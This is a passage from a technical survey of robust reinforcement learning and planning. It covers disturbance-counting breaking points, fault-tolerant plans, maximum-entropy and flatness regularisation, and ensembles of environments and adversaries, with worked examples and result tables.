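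The expected breaking point suits environments where disturbances are common, but Grover and colleagues warn that it can hide rare, critical situations in which a few disturbances are enough to cause failure. They therefore consider the worst-case figure more informative for guarantees.

Some strategies fail only if disturbances never stop, so the useful measure is how frequent the disturbances must be to cause failure. Suppose a robot needs ten successful moves in a row to reach its target, and any disturbance sends it back to the start. No finite number of disturbances can keep it from the target forever, but one on every tenth move can, so it fails at a disturbance frequency of 10%. A robot that needs only two successful moves in a row is much harder to stop, because it fails only at a frequency of 50%.

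### How hard the calculation is

The expected breaking point of a given strategy is the easiest to calculate. It is the lowest expected number of disturbances needed to break the strategy. Finding it is a stochastic shortest path problem in which each disturbance adds 1 to the path length and every other step adds 0, and it takes polynomial time. Finding the strategy with the highest expected breaking point is a two-player version of the problem, which current methods solve only approximately.

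The worst-case count takes more work to compute. For a given strategy, the algorithm solves one linear program for each additional disturbance until the strategy breaks. To find the best strategy, it solves a series of quadratic programs. Both problems are in PSPACE, so a computer can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. The worst-case frequency is easier to compute. For a given strategy, this takes polynomial time. Finding the best strategy is in NP, so a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, though finding one may be slow.

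A strategy with the highest worst-case breaking point may also need to remember how many disturbances have occurred. Grover and colleagues give an example where a strategy that keeps count has a breaking point of 2, which no strategy without memory can reach. They prove that such a strategy never needs any memory beyond this counter. The paper contains proofs and algorithms but no experiments.

### Plans that tolerate k failures

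Researchers in automated planning developed a similar idea earlier. In *Fault Tolerant Planning* (2004), Jensen, Veloso and Bryant introduced plans that reach their goal despite up to n faults. Domshlak's 2013 paper of the same name presents this as a compromise between the "extreme optimism" of classical planning, which assumes every action works, and the "extreme pessimism" of preparing for every possible outcome at every step.

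In Domshlak's example, a robot crosses a small road network where some roads can cause a flat tyre. If the plan need not tolerate any faults, the robot drives straight to the destination. To tolerate one fault, it picks up a spare tyre along the way, and to tolerate two, it first makes a detour to collect a second spare. Domshlak proved that if each action has one intended outcome and the number of faults is fixed, deciding whether such a plan exists is in the same complexity class as classical planning (PSPACE).

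Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues, in *Action-Failure Resilient Planning* (2023), consider actions that simply do nothing when they fail, as when a road turns out to be closed. They also assume that the agent can't try a failed action again. A state then tolerates k failures if the agent has already reached its goal, or if it has an action that meets two conditions:

- If the action works, it leads to a state that also tolerates k failures.
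- If it fails, the agent can still reach the goal from where it is without that action, and can tolerate k − 1 further failures.

One example is a map of seven places connected by road, rail and air. A traveller at D can reach the destination, G, by car or by train, or can drive to F and take a train from there. D therefore tolerates two failures. F has only that train, so it tolerates none. The traveller starts at A, and every plan from there that tolerates two failures goes through B and D.

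Aineto and colleagues' algorithm, RESPLAN, repeatedly calls an ordinary planner to check whether the agent could still reach the goal after each possible failure. They tested it on 136 problems, with a limit of 30 minutes for each, and compared it with MyND and FOND-SAT, two general planners for actions with uncertain outcomes. The table gives the number of problems for which each program found a suitable plan.

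| Failures to tolerate | RESPLAN | MyND | FOND-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 19 | 13 |
| 2 | 41 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

RESPLAN found plans that survive three or four failures only among the 30 problems that the researchers had built to allow many alternatives. It found none for the other 106 problems, which came from planning competitions. Many of these may have no such plan, but the programs could prove this for only a few. MyND was somewhat better than RESPLAN at such proofs. Rovetta, Gerevini and colleagues have since made RESPLAN substantially faster, especially when no resilient plan exists (*Improving Resilient Planning Through Landmarks and Regressed State Formulas*, 2025).

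In *Fault-Tolerant Planning Under Uncertainty*, Pineda et al. (2013) planned for at most k faults in environments with random outcomes and replanned during execution. Performance could be close to optimal even when more than k faults occurred. Planning with a small k can therefore save computing time in practice, as well as provide a guarantee.

### Counts, probabilities and adversaries

The two-route example supports Grover and colleagues' complaint that averages hide fragile decisions. At a tremble rate of 1%, the short route has an expected return of 14.58, which doesn't show that a single slip turns a return of 16 into −20. Samuel and colleagues add that a strategy's probability of success doesn't show whether it is certain to succeed when there are no large disturbances. A breaking point does show this. It also remains valid when errors come in runs, which the guarantee for an adversary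 with a fixed override probability doesn't cover. For example, a robot that falls only after two slips in a row has a breaking point of 2 whether its slips are independent or come in pairs.

But an agent that slips on 1% of its steps should still take the short route, because that route's return of 14.58 is higher than the long route's 12. If the goal is only to arrive safely, counting errors leads to the long route at every slip rate. If the goal also requires a return above 12, the long route no longer qualifies, and counting errors leads to the short route even at a slip rate of 10%. The designer doesn't have to choose an error rate, but the route then depends on which goal the designer chooses.

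Counting can also favour the more dangerous of two routes. Suppose one route has a single exposed step, where a slip causes a fall. Another has 100 exposed steps, and the robot falls if it slips on any two of them. The second route has the higher breaking point. But if each step has an independent 1% chance of a slip, the robot falls on 1% of trips along the first route and 26% along the second. The second route is safer only if the slip rate is below about 0.02%.

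If every disturbance has a similar small probability e, a strategy with breaking point b fails in a task of fixed length with a probability roughly proportional to e to the power b. When e is small enough, the strategy with the higher breaking point is always less likely to fail. Counting errors therefore suits the rare events that Dallal and colleagues had in mind, but it is a poor guide for a motor that slips every few minutes. Telling these cases apart requires at least a rough idea of the error rate.

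The coffee robot example also supports Grover and colleagues' complaint that fully adversarial models rule out efficient paths. The complaint is weaker against the limited adversaries of Tessler and colleagues or Nie and colleagues.

Another weakness is that the method counts all disturbances equally, so two light gusts count for more than one engine failure. Grover and colleagues reply that assigning precise weights takes detailed knowledge of the domain. They note that the framework could use weights, but leave this to future work. Less likely disturbances would naturally get larger weights, but choosing those weights requires the probabilities that the method was meant to avoid.

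All these methods also need an explicit model of the environment and of what can go wrong. RESPLAN makes the simplest assumption about errors, that a failed action changes nothing, which would be wrong for a robot that drops what it is carrying. Grover and colleagues point out that a program can estimate the environment's transition probabilities from data, but the data would show the effects of a disturbance only if one had occurred during collection. The exact algorithms also have to work through the model's states, and a camera-guided robot has far too many for that.

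### Could a policy learn to survive more disturbances?

Grover and colleagues use a construction in their proofs that suggests a way to train such a policy. They add to each state the number of disturbances an adversary has left, starting at k. After each choice by the agent, the adversary either does nothing or uses up one disturbance. This is an ordinary two-player game, so one could in principle train the agent against an adversary, as Pinto and colleagues do. The breaking point would be a poor training signal because it changes only by whole numbers, but the agent could learn to reduce its probability of failure against k disturbances. The trainer could start with k = 1 and raise k whenever the agent can withstand that many disturbances.

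This adversary can choose when to take over, unlike one that does so at random. With k = 1, it can always push the agent off the short route, so the agent learns to take the long one. If the adversary instead overrode 1% of actions at random, the agent would still take the short route.

The agent may also need to know how many disturbances have already happened. In a deterministic environment, it can detect a disturbance by comparing the state it intended to reach with the state it is in, as Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann note. In a random environment, a disturbance can look like an ordinary random outcome. A simulator can provide the count during training, but the agent would have to estimate it once deployed.

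Training would also give up the exact guarantee. If a trained adversary breaks a policy with two disturbances, the breaking point is at most 2. If it fails, the policy may be robust, or the adversary may have missed the weak point. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) addresses a similar problem in a rover whose planner is a foundation model, a large general-purpose neural network. The paper proves that a mission ends with probability one even if actions fail, provided the planner is complete, meaning it finds a plan whenever one exists. Nobody can prove completeness for a foundation model, so the researchers ran the full system and measured how often the model succeeded. Testing a learned policy could likewise lower the estimate of its breaking point, but could not prove that the true value is that high.

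## Can a policy become robust without meeting any perturbation in training?

All the methods so far need some information about the errors to start, even if only a list of possible disturbances, but regularisation does not. The designer changes the training objective instead of the training environment, for instance by adding a bonus for varied actions or a penalty for abrupt ones.

### A bonus for random actions

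Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards an agent for being unpredictable. The entropy of a policy in state s is

H(π(· | s)) = −Σ over a of π(a | s) × log π(a | s).

This is zero if the policy always takes the same action, and log 2, or about 0.69, if it tosses a fair coin between two. The agent maximises the expected sum, over all steps, of

r(s, a) + τ × H(π(· | s)),

where the temperature τ sets how much reward the agent will give up for more randomness. The resulting policy gives every action some probability. It is very random where several actions are about equally good, and nearly deterministic where one is much better than the rest.

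Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, use rock-paper-scissors to explain why this might help. A player who always chooses rock loses to anyone who notices, but an opponent can't exploit a player who chooses at random. Randomness also helps an agent that can try again but doesn't remember its earlier attempts. Suppose a cookie is in one of two jars, with an 80% chance that it is in the left one. An agent that always opens the left jar will never find the cookie if it is in the right one. Eysenbach and Levine proved that the agent needs the fewest attempts on average if it picks each jar with a probability proportional to the square root of the probability that the jar holds the cookie. Here that means opening the left jar two times out of three, which takes 1.8 attempts on average, compared with 2 for a fair coin. With a suitable reward, maximum-entropy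 learning produces this policy.

### Why entropy protects against altered rewards

The connection with the worst case is easiest to see in a problem with only one step. Set the temperature to 1. An adversary who knows the policy can replace the reward r(a) of each action with r̃(a), provided that

Σ over a of exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ exp(B).

B is the adversary's budget. Lowering the reward of one action uses up the budget exponentially fast, and raising the reward of another frees some of it. The worst case follows in four steps:

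1. Call the sum on the left Z, and divide each of its terms by Z. The results, q(a), are positive and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution.
2. Rearranging gives r̃(a) = r(a) − log q(a) − log Z. The policy's expected altered reward is therefore its expected original reward, plus −Σ π(a) log q(a), minus log Z.
3. By a standard inequality named after Gibbs, −Σ π(a) log q(a) is smallest when q equals π. It is then the entropy H(π).
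4. The adversary can make log Z as large as B, but no larger.

The lowest expected reward is therefore

E[r(a)] + H(π) − B.

Since B is the same for every policy, the policy that maximises reward plus entropy also has the best worst case, whatever the budget. The adversary produces this worst case by setting r̃(a) to r(a) − log π(a) − B, which lowers the reward most for the actions the policy takes most often.

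The following numbers are for two actions with rewards of 2 and 1, and a budget of 1.

| Probability of the better action | Expected reward | Entropy | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 73% | 1.73 | 0.58 | 1.31 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.69 | 1.19 |

The maximum-entropy policy is in the middle row. The adversary's best response to it makes both actions worth 1.31, so the agent would gain nothing by changing its probabilities.

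Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved the corresponding theorem for tasks with many steps, assuming that all rewards are finite and that the policy gives every action a positive probability. The budget then applies to an average over the states the policy visits, so the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small ones in many.

### From rewards to dynamics

To extend the result to changed dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine turn a change in the transition probabilities into a change in the reward. If a transition becomes less likely than it was in training, they treat this as a penalty on that transition. The argument needs positive rewards, and the agent must train on a more pessimistic reward than the one the designer cares about. For an episode of T steps, this is

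r̄(s, a) = (1/T) × log r(s, a) + H(s′ | s, a).

The logarithm makes very low rewards count heavily. For example, an even chance of 1 or 100 is worth the same as a certain reward of 10. The second term, the entropy of the next state, favours actions with random outcomes because an adversary should find them harder to exploit. If the dynamics are equally random everywhere, this term is constant and the designer can leave it out.

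Suppose a policy scores J on the entropy objective in the nominal environment with the reward r̄. The theorem states that its worst-case score on the entropy objective with the original reward is at least T × exp(J). The worst case covers all transition probabilities P̃ for which the expected sum, over the states visited, of

log Σ over a′ and s′ of P(s′ | s, a′) / P̃(s′ | s, a′)

stays within a budget. For problems with separate actions, Eysenbach and Levine proved that this budget is at least T times the policy's average entropy. A higher temperature makes the policy more random and so raises this minimum.

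For a given original reward, raising the temperature makes the set of altered rewards smaller. But if the set has to contain one particular altered reward, raising the temperature can make it include more of the rewards similar to that one. A higher temperature therefore doesn't always make a policy more robust.

### Tests with obstacles and displaced objects

Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck across an empty table, then put an obstacle in the way. An arm trained with almost no entropy bonus always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and often got around it. In another test, they moved the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. Policies trained at several temperatures all did well without this disturbance, but only the one trained at the highest temperature withstood the larger displacements.

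They also searched for the worst position of the hole in a task where the arm inserts a peg. Both policies succeeded when the hole moved only slightly, only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded when it moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither succeeded when it moved farther.

Adding noise to an ordinary policy did not have the same effect. In a navigation task, the noisy policy could get around a new obstacle, but it also strayed into areas with a large penalty. The maximum-entropy policy was nearly deterministic beside those areas and became more random after passing them.

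On simulated robots with altered masses, maximum-entropy learning at a high temperature did at least about as well as both versions of Tessler and colleagues' adversarial training. It is also much simpler, because there is no second policy to train. None of the policies had trained on the perturbation they were tested on, whether that was the altered masses, the obstacle, the moved puck or the moved hole, so these experiments don't show how much protection a designer would lose by not training on the right perturbation. None of the experiments involved replacing or disturbing an action during execution.

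A further experiment used the worst altered reward, r(s, a) − log π(a | s), on four robot tasks. Maximum-entropy learning did better than fictitious play, a method that trains against adversarial rewards. But in expectation this altered reward equals the original reward plus the policy's entropy, the quantity maximum-entropy learning maximises. The result confirms the theorem but does not show that a real agent would meet the rewards in this set.

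### An uncertainty set that nobody chose

In maximum-entropy learning, the uncertainty set depends on the temperature, the reward and the policy, so the designer can only work out after training which errors the set covers.

The theorem does not cover some simple perturbations. In a worked example, Eysenbach and Levine let an adversary shift the next state by a fixed amount and also make the dynamics noisier. They point out that the penalty would be infinite if the noise stayed the same, so the theorem excludes a steady push that adds no noise, however weak. The obstacle on the table makes some transitions that occurred in training impossible, which makes the denominator in the formula zero. The theorem therefore does not cover this case either, even though the policy often got around the obstacle.

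Occasional trembles change the formula much less. If an agent trembles at rate e, every transition keeps at least a fraction 1 − e of its original probability, so trembling adds at most −log(1 − e) per step, or 0.11 at a tremble rate of 10%. But the guaranteed minimum budget comes from the policy's entropy, and the policy of an agent that must act precisely has very little entropy. So the theorem may offer the least protection on a route beside a drop, where a tremble does the most harm.

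In the two-route example, the temperature τ determines which route is better in training. Suppose each of four steps on the long route offers two equally good actions, while one of the two actions at each exposed step leads over the edge. Choosing at random on the long route does not reduce the reward and adds a bonus of 0.69τ per step, or 2.77τ in total. Beside the drop, the agent has to avoid almost all randomness, so its bonus there is close to zero. The long route is therefore better in training if 12 + 2.77τ is more than 16, which requires τ to be above 1.44.

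| Temperature | Chance of taking the long route | Return without trembles | Return with 10% trembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 15.1 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 68% | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 85% | 12.6 | 10.8 |

The method succeeds here without any information about trembles. The agent finds the safer route because that route leaves more room for variation. The bonus is only a rough stand-in for safety, though, because the number of good actions on the long route can change the agent's preference without changing the chance of a fall. If that route offered three good actions at each step instead of two, the threshold temperature would fall to 0.91. If it offered only one, the agent would prefer the short route at every temperature.

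The agent does meet errors of a kind in training because it takes random actions, as Sarsa does in the cliff-walking task. But unlike a worn motor, it avoids these errors where they would do harm.

### Flat optima

A second approach is to study the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers in its neural network. An optimum is flat if small changes to these parameters hardly affect the return. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier work that connects the two approaches. In that work, maximum-entropy solutions tend to be flat, and the entropy bonus smooths the objective that the algorithm optimises.

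Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that flatness also protects against errors in actions. Their proof assumes that the policy adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size to a mean action, which the network computes from the state. It then goes as follows:

1. Shift the parameters by a small amount v. The mean action in state s changes by about J(s)v, where J(s) is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the sensitivity of each component of the action to each parameter.
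2. Moving the mean of a Gaussian has the same effect as adding the same amount to every action drawn from it. The new policy therefore behaves like the old one with an error of J(s)v in each action.
3. If the optimum is flat, the return stays the same when the parameters shift. It must therefore also stay the same under these action errors.

According to the theorem, a policy whose return is constant for all parameter shifts up to a distance d is robust to action errors up to some size, which is at most about ‖J‖ × d.

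The proof covers only errors that some shift of the parameters can produce. Suppose a steering policy computes its action as ks + b, where s is the distance from the centre of the lane. Raising b by 0.1 adds 0.1 to every action, like a constant pull on the wheel. But no change to k and b can add 0.1 on one step and subtract 0.1 on the next if s is the same both times. The proof therefore doesn't cover errors that are independent from step to step, or adversaries that choose a new error at every step.

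The theorem's size limit is also a maximum, while a designer would want to know the smallest error that could do harm. If the parameters strongly affect one motor and barely affect another, ‖J‖ is large even though the proof establishes little about errors in the second motor. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates the result under the added assumption that the Jacobian has full row rank. For each sufficiently small action error in a single state, there is then a parameter shift that produces it, though the shift may have to be large. The restated result still doesn't cover separate errors in different states.

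### Training for flatness

Lee and Yoon look for flat optima by combining PPO with sharpness-aware minimisation. Each update has four stages:

1. Collect experience with the current policy in the unperturbed environment.
2. Calculate which small change to the parameters would do the most harm.
3. Move the parameters a fixed distance, the radius, in that direction and calculate how best to improve the policy from there.
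4. Return to the original parameters and apply that improvement.

This method trains the policy against an adversary that alters the network instead of the environment. In a navigation task with a narrow gap between two obstacles, a policy trained with ordinary PPO took the shortest path through the gap, while the flatter policy kept a safer distance from the obstacles.

Lee and Yoon then tested their method on three simulated robots, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 to every action. They compared it with PPO, the adversarial training of Pinto and colleagues, and Robust Natural Actor-Critic (RNAC), which optimizes a policy for the worst transition probabilities in a given set. The table shows returns averaged over five training runs, without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.2.

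| Robot | PPO | RNAC | Pinto and colleagues | Lee and Yoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,758 → 1,469 | 5,484 → 2,014 | 4,996 → 3,412 | 6,523 → 4,949 |
| Hopper | 3,217 → 1,467 | 3,445 → 1,321 | 2,819 → 1,645 | 3,766 → 2,312 |
| Walker2d | 4,883 → 607 | 4,147 → 652 | 4,020 → 764 | 5,129 → 2,033 |

The flatter policies had the highest returns with and without noise. They also kept the largest share of their return under noise, though they lost 60% of it on Walker2d. None of the competing policies had trained with the Gaussian noise used in the test. That missing comparison is important because adding noise to the actions during training sometimes worked almost as well as a purpose-built method in Nie and colleagues' experiments.

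The tests also varied the mass of the robot's torso from 0.5 to 1.5 times its normal value, and friction from 0.4 to 1.6 times. With 20% more mass, PPO's return on Walker2d fell from 4,957 to 782, while the flatter policy's return rose slightly, from 5,205 to 5,284. The return of Pinto and colleagues' policy fell only slightly, from 4,393 to 4,343. With 12% less friction, return on Hopper fell by about half under PPO and by a fifth under the new method. The proof doesn't cover changes in mass or friction, and Lee and Yoon offer only an informal argument that flatness should help with them too.

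An appendix repeats the tests with TRPO, an older algorithm related to PPO. The results for action noise are similar, with flatness training raising HalfCheetah's return from 1,502 to 3,975. The appendix's mass and friction results cannot be used as evidence, because all twelve figures for ordinary TRPO are identical to those for ordinary PPO, and separate training runs would not produce such a match.

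Direct measurements support the claim that the method finds flatter optima. Compared with ordinary PPO, it reduced the largest curvature of the return surface from 15,193 to 276 on HalfCheetah and from 7,240 to 272 on Walker2d, but only from 131 to 81 on Hopper. Hopper also had the smallest gain in the share of return kept under noise. Yet PPO's optimum on Hopper was flatter than the new method's optima on the other two robots, and the PPO policy still lost more than half its return under noise. Curvature may therefore help to compare two policies for one robot, but it is a poor measure of how robust a policy is in absolute terms.

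The extra protection is cheap. The method reached an average return of 3,000 on Hopper in 590 seconds, compared with 547 for PPO and 2,411 for the adversarial training. The radius needs care, however. On Hopper, 0.01 worked best, values of 0.005 and below gave little benefit, and values of 0.05 and above made training unstable. (Another passage in the same appendix names 0.05 as the best value.)

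Other researchers have had similar results. *Improving Generalization of Robot Locomotion* (2024) reports that sharpness-aware training made simulated walking robots more tolerant of action noise than the standard version of the same gradient-based method did. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies the idea to training language models.

### Regular movements

*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewards the agent for behaviour with a regular pattern. Total correlation measures how much shorter a description of a whole sequence is than separate descriptions of its parts. Ten independent coin tosses have a total correlation of zero. Ten copies of a single toss take ten bits to describe separately but one bit together, so their total correlation is nine bits. Similarly, a steady gait has a shorter description than a series of unrelated steps.

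Because the algorithm cannot calculate this quantity directly for a robot, it trains two networks to predict the next action and a compressed version of the next state from everything that came before, and it rewards the policy when these predictions are good. An agent with a steady rhythm should react less to small, irrelevant variations. The method builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard maximum-entropy algorithm, so it combines the prediction bonus with an entropy bonus.

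You et al. tested the method on eight simulated control tasks with 20 training runs each. They added Gaussian noise of several strengths to the actions, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.1 to the observations. They also multiplied the robots' masses by factors between 0.25 and 1.75. None of the method's competitors had trained on these perturbations. The method had the best average return under both kinds of noise, but under changes in mass it led only when the changes were small.

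The method also did better than SAC without perturbations, so part of its lead is not due to robustness. On Hopper Stand, for example, it scored 933 compared with 683 for SAC. Walker Stand allows a fairer comparison because the two methods scored almost the same there without noise (983 and 985). The new method still did much better when noise disturbed the actions. Increasing the weight of the new bonus made the policy more robust to all three kinds of perturbation without lowering its nominal performance.

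### Entropy combined with planning

*Inherently Robust Control through Maximum-Entropy Learning-Based Rollout* (Bok, Mirchev and colleagues, 2025) combines an entropy bonus with planning at run time. The method, MELRO, first learns a policy, an estimate of future returns and a model of the world in the unperturbed environment. Then, at each step of execution, it simulates a short series of actions suggested by the policy, adjusts them to increase the predicted reward plus entropy, and carries out the first one.

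Bok and colleagues compared MELRO with a policy trained by domain randomisation over the full range of test perturbations. They changed limb lengths and joint damping, and in other tests disabled one joint at a time. A disabled joint is an extreme execution error because the intended movement never takes place. The randomised policy had the best average return when limb lengths or damping changed, but MELRO did better with disabled joints, especially on a four-legged robot. Bok and colleagues suggest that the randomised policy had to compromise between too many different faults.

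In a simple maze, robustness depended heavily on the choice of training perturbations. Agents trained without obstacles were tested with three blocks between the start and the goal. An agent without an entropy bonus always got stuck, while MELRO usually found a way round. A policy trained with blocks in one part of the maze took a long detour and earned the most reward in the blocked maze. Another policy, trained with blocks that could appear on any path, learned to take roughly the shortest route regardless and did worse than MELRO.

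Training with an entropy bonus could also make performance worse. With one of the hip joints of a running robot disabled, the maximum-entropy policy did not move until MELRO's planner was added. With some other joints disabled, both the maximum-entropy policy and MELRO did slightly worse than a policy trained without an entropy bonus. Over 20 attempts on a real robot arm, MELRO finished on average 11.7% closer to its target than the maximum-entropy policy alone. None of the versions trained without an entropy bonus moved safely enough to test.

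These results overstate how much MELRO can do without information about the perturbation. Bok and colleagues chose the entropy weight for the maze by testing policies in the blocked maze, and they tuned the planner separately for each perturbation in the simulations. They therefore used a disabled joint to choose MELRO's settings, even though its networks never trained on one.

### Limits on abrupt reactions

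Another option is to limit how sharply a policy reacts to small changes in its observations. A policy has a Lipschitz constant of L if a change of size x in the observation never changes the action by more than Lx. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies such a limit to policies trained to imitate an expert's recorded actions. Training penalizes the network whenever an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant exceeds a value chosen by the designer.

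For a deterministic policy, they prove that observation errors of up to ε lower the expected return by at most

[L_r + γ × R_max × L_P / (1 − γ)] × Lε / (1 − γ),

where R_max is the highest possible reward per step, and L_r and L_P limit how quickly the rewards and transition probabilities change. This bound can be very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and all the other constants equal to 1, an observation error of only 0.01 gives a bound of about 100. That is the highest return possible, so the guarantee is empty.

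Lowering the upper limit on L strengthens the guarantee but can stop the policy from copying the expert accurately. Wu, Jin and colleagues point out that the total loss compared with the expert can be as large as the imitation error plus the loss from observation errors. Balancing a pole, for example, requires a strong reaction to a small tilt, so a policy that is too smooth would let the pole fall even with perfect sensors.

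Their experiments disturb the observations, not the actions, of three simulated robots and a pole on a cart, and the guarantee doesn't carry over to execution errors. For example, a policy that ignores its observations has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so a faulty sensor can't change its actions. But the policy also can't correct its course after an execution error.

### Is the temperature a model of the perturbation?

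Each method has a setting that determines how much protection the agent gets: the temperature, the radius, the weight of the total-correlation bonus or the Lipschitz limit. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) shows that maximising reward plus any concave regulariser gives the same policy as preparing for an adversary that alters the reward and is penalised for doing so. The regulariser determines how heavily each alteration is penalised. A designer who adds an entropy bonus is therefore choosing an adversary, even with no particular error in mind.

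In the two-route example, an agent that never trembles earns most at a temperature close to zero, so unperturbed training gives no reason to choose a temperature of 2. The best temperature is low at a tremble rate of 1% and high at 10%, so choosing one requires either an estimate of the tremble rate or a trial in which the agent trembles, as when Bok and colleagues tested their policies in the blocked maze. The chosen temperature then encodes a crude model of the perturbation in a single number.

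The case for flatness and total correlation is somewhat better, because both often raised nominal performance as well. A designer could choose the radius by its results in the unperturbed environment and also get some protection against noise. Lee and Yoon's experiments make this a reasonable bet for simulated robots with noisy motors. But the setting with the best nominal return may not be the one that best withstands slips, and only a test with slips could show whether it is.

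## What do ensembles add?

A designer can use several environments, adversaries, value estimates or policies instead of one. Researchers call any such group an ensemble, although each kind serves a different purpose and requires different information about the errors.

| Members | Purpose | Information about the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | make one policy work under many conditions | a list of what can vary, with a range or distribution for each item |
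| Adversaries | stop the policy from fitting a single opponent | how an adversary can interfere, and how strongly |
| Value estimates | penalise actions whose value is uncertain | none |
| Policies | give the agent something to switch to | none in training, but trials under the new conditions |

### Training in many environments

Domain randomisation trains a policy for the best average return across randomly varied environments. A designer must list what could vary, such as friction, body mass or the delay before a motor responds, and choose a range for each. To prepare an agent for trembles, the designer would draw a tremble rate for each episode.

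Training a policy on a range of conditions doesn't guarantee that it performs well within that range. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) used domain randomisation to train the running robot HalfCheetah, with friction between 0.1 and 0.9 times the normal value and mass between 0.5 and 1.5 times. Over the same range of conditions, this policy's return averaged 3,864, while a policy trained only with normal physics averaged 5,659. The randomised policy ran well on slippery floors but badly in all other conditions. Optimising for the average can't fully explain this, because the other policy had the better average, so the training itself must have gone wrong. When the friction range was 0.5 to 1.5 instead, domain randomisation gave the most robust policy.

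Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, concentrate on the environments where the policy does badly. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw 240 simulated robots from the distribution and run the current policy once on each.
2. Keep only the runs with the lowest returns, a fraction ε of the total.
3. Improve the policy using those runs.

The objective is approximately the average return in the worst fraction ε of cases, known as the conditional value at risk. The method is ordinary domain randomisation when ε = 1 and approaches worst-case training as ε shrinks. Small values of ε made learning unstable at the start, so the first 100 rounds use all the runs.

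The following results are for Hopper, the one-legged robot, with varying mass, friction, joint damping and inertia.

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average robot | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| All runs (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Varying the robot almost doubled the mean return. Training on the worst tenth of runs then doubled the 10th-percentile return and lowered the mean by only 5%. A stricter setting added little further benefit.

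Each robot makes only one run, so the worst runs include some that were merely unlucky. Suppose the tremble rate is exactly 1% in every environment of the two-route example, which leaves no uncertainty about the rate. The short route is then the better choice, worth 14.58. But 3.9% of runs along it end in a fall, which lowers the average of the worst tenth to 1.8. With ε = 0.1, the agent would therefore take the long route.

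Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained a policy with the robot's mass fixed and the other three properties varied, then tested it on robots of different masses. It coped with a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when the mass had varied in training too. If the initial distribution is badly wrong, their method can correct it with data from the real system. In one test the true robot lay far outside the likely part of the distribution, and 11 episodes on it supplied the missing model of the perturbation and were enough to find a good policy.

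### Letting the ranges grow

If a designer doesn't know how wide the ranges should be, an algorithm can adjust them during training. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) did this in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, where they trained a policy for a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation. Training began in a single environment calibrated to the real hand. The algorithm repeatedly set one property of the environment to the edge of its current range and measured the policy's performance there. It widened the range if performance was above one threshold and narrowed it if performance was below another.

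The properties included delayed actions and slack in the motors, which are execution errors. The researchers also added disturbances from random neural networks to cover physical effects that nobody had listed. The policy had a memory, so it could adjust to the hand it was controlling. Training took about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

The thresholds do part of the job of an error model. In the two-route example, the agent's final choice depends on the threshold and not on the true tremble rate. Suppose the algorithm starts with a tremble rate of zero, draws rates evenly from the current range, and widens that range as long as the return at its upper edge is above 10. On the short route, the return falls to 10 at a rate of 4.5%. The average return over the range is still 12.9, which is more than the 12 that the long route returns at every rate, so the agent stays on the short route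 and the range stops growing. With a threshold of 8, the range would reach 5.9%, where the long route becomes better on average. The agent would then switch, and the range could grow without limit because the return would stay at 12.

### Why one adversary may not be enough

An agent trained against a single adversary can overfit to that adversary's behavior. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk east in a side wind. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may topple when the wind stops or changes direction. Adding a little random variation to the north wind would not prepare the robot for a strong, steady wind from the south.

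The method trains several adversaries at once. It picks one at random for each episode, and only that adversary and the agent learn from the episode. If the agent becomes too used to a north wind, another adversary can gain by blowing from the south. The objective doesn't require the adversaries to differ, so their differences come from their random initial weights and from chance during training.

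The adversaries use a variant of Tessler and colleagues' noisy interference. Each can shift every component of an action, which ranges from −1 to 1, by up to 0.25 in either direction. Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between separate training runs to test whether agents could withstand only the adversaries they had trained against. Agents trained against one adversary did well against their own and very badly against those from other runs, even though all the adversaries had the same limits. Agents trained against three did about as well after a swap as before.

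The researchers then removed the adversaries and changed the friction of individual body parts. The table shows the average return over ten training runs.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

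The extra adversaries helped a lot on Hopper but hardly at all on Ant. On Hopper, performance declined when there were more than about three adversaries, perhaps because each one then had fewer episodes to learn from. The comparison slightly overstates how well all the methods perform, because the researchers chose the training settings by testing policies with altered mass and friction.

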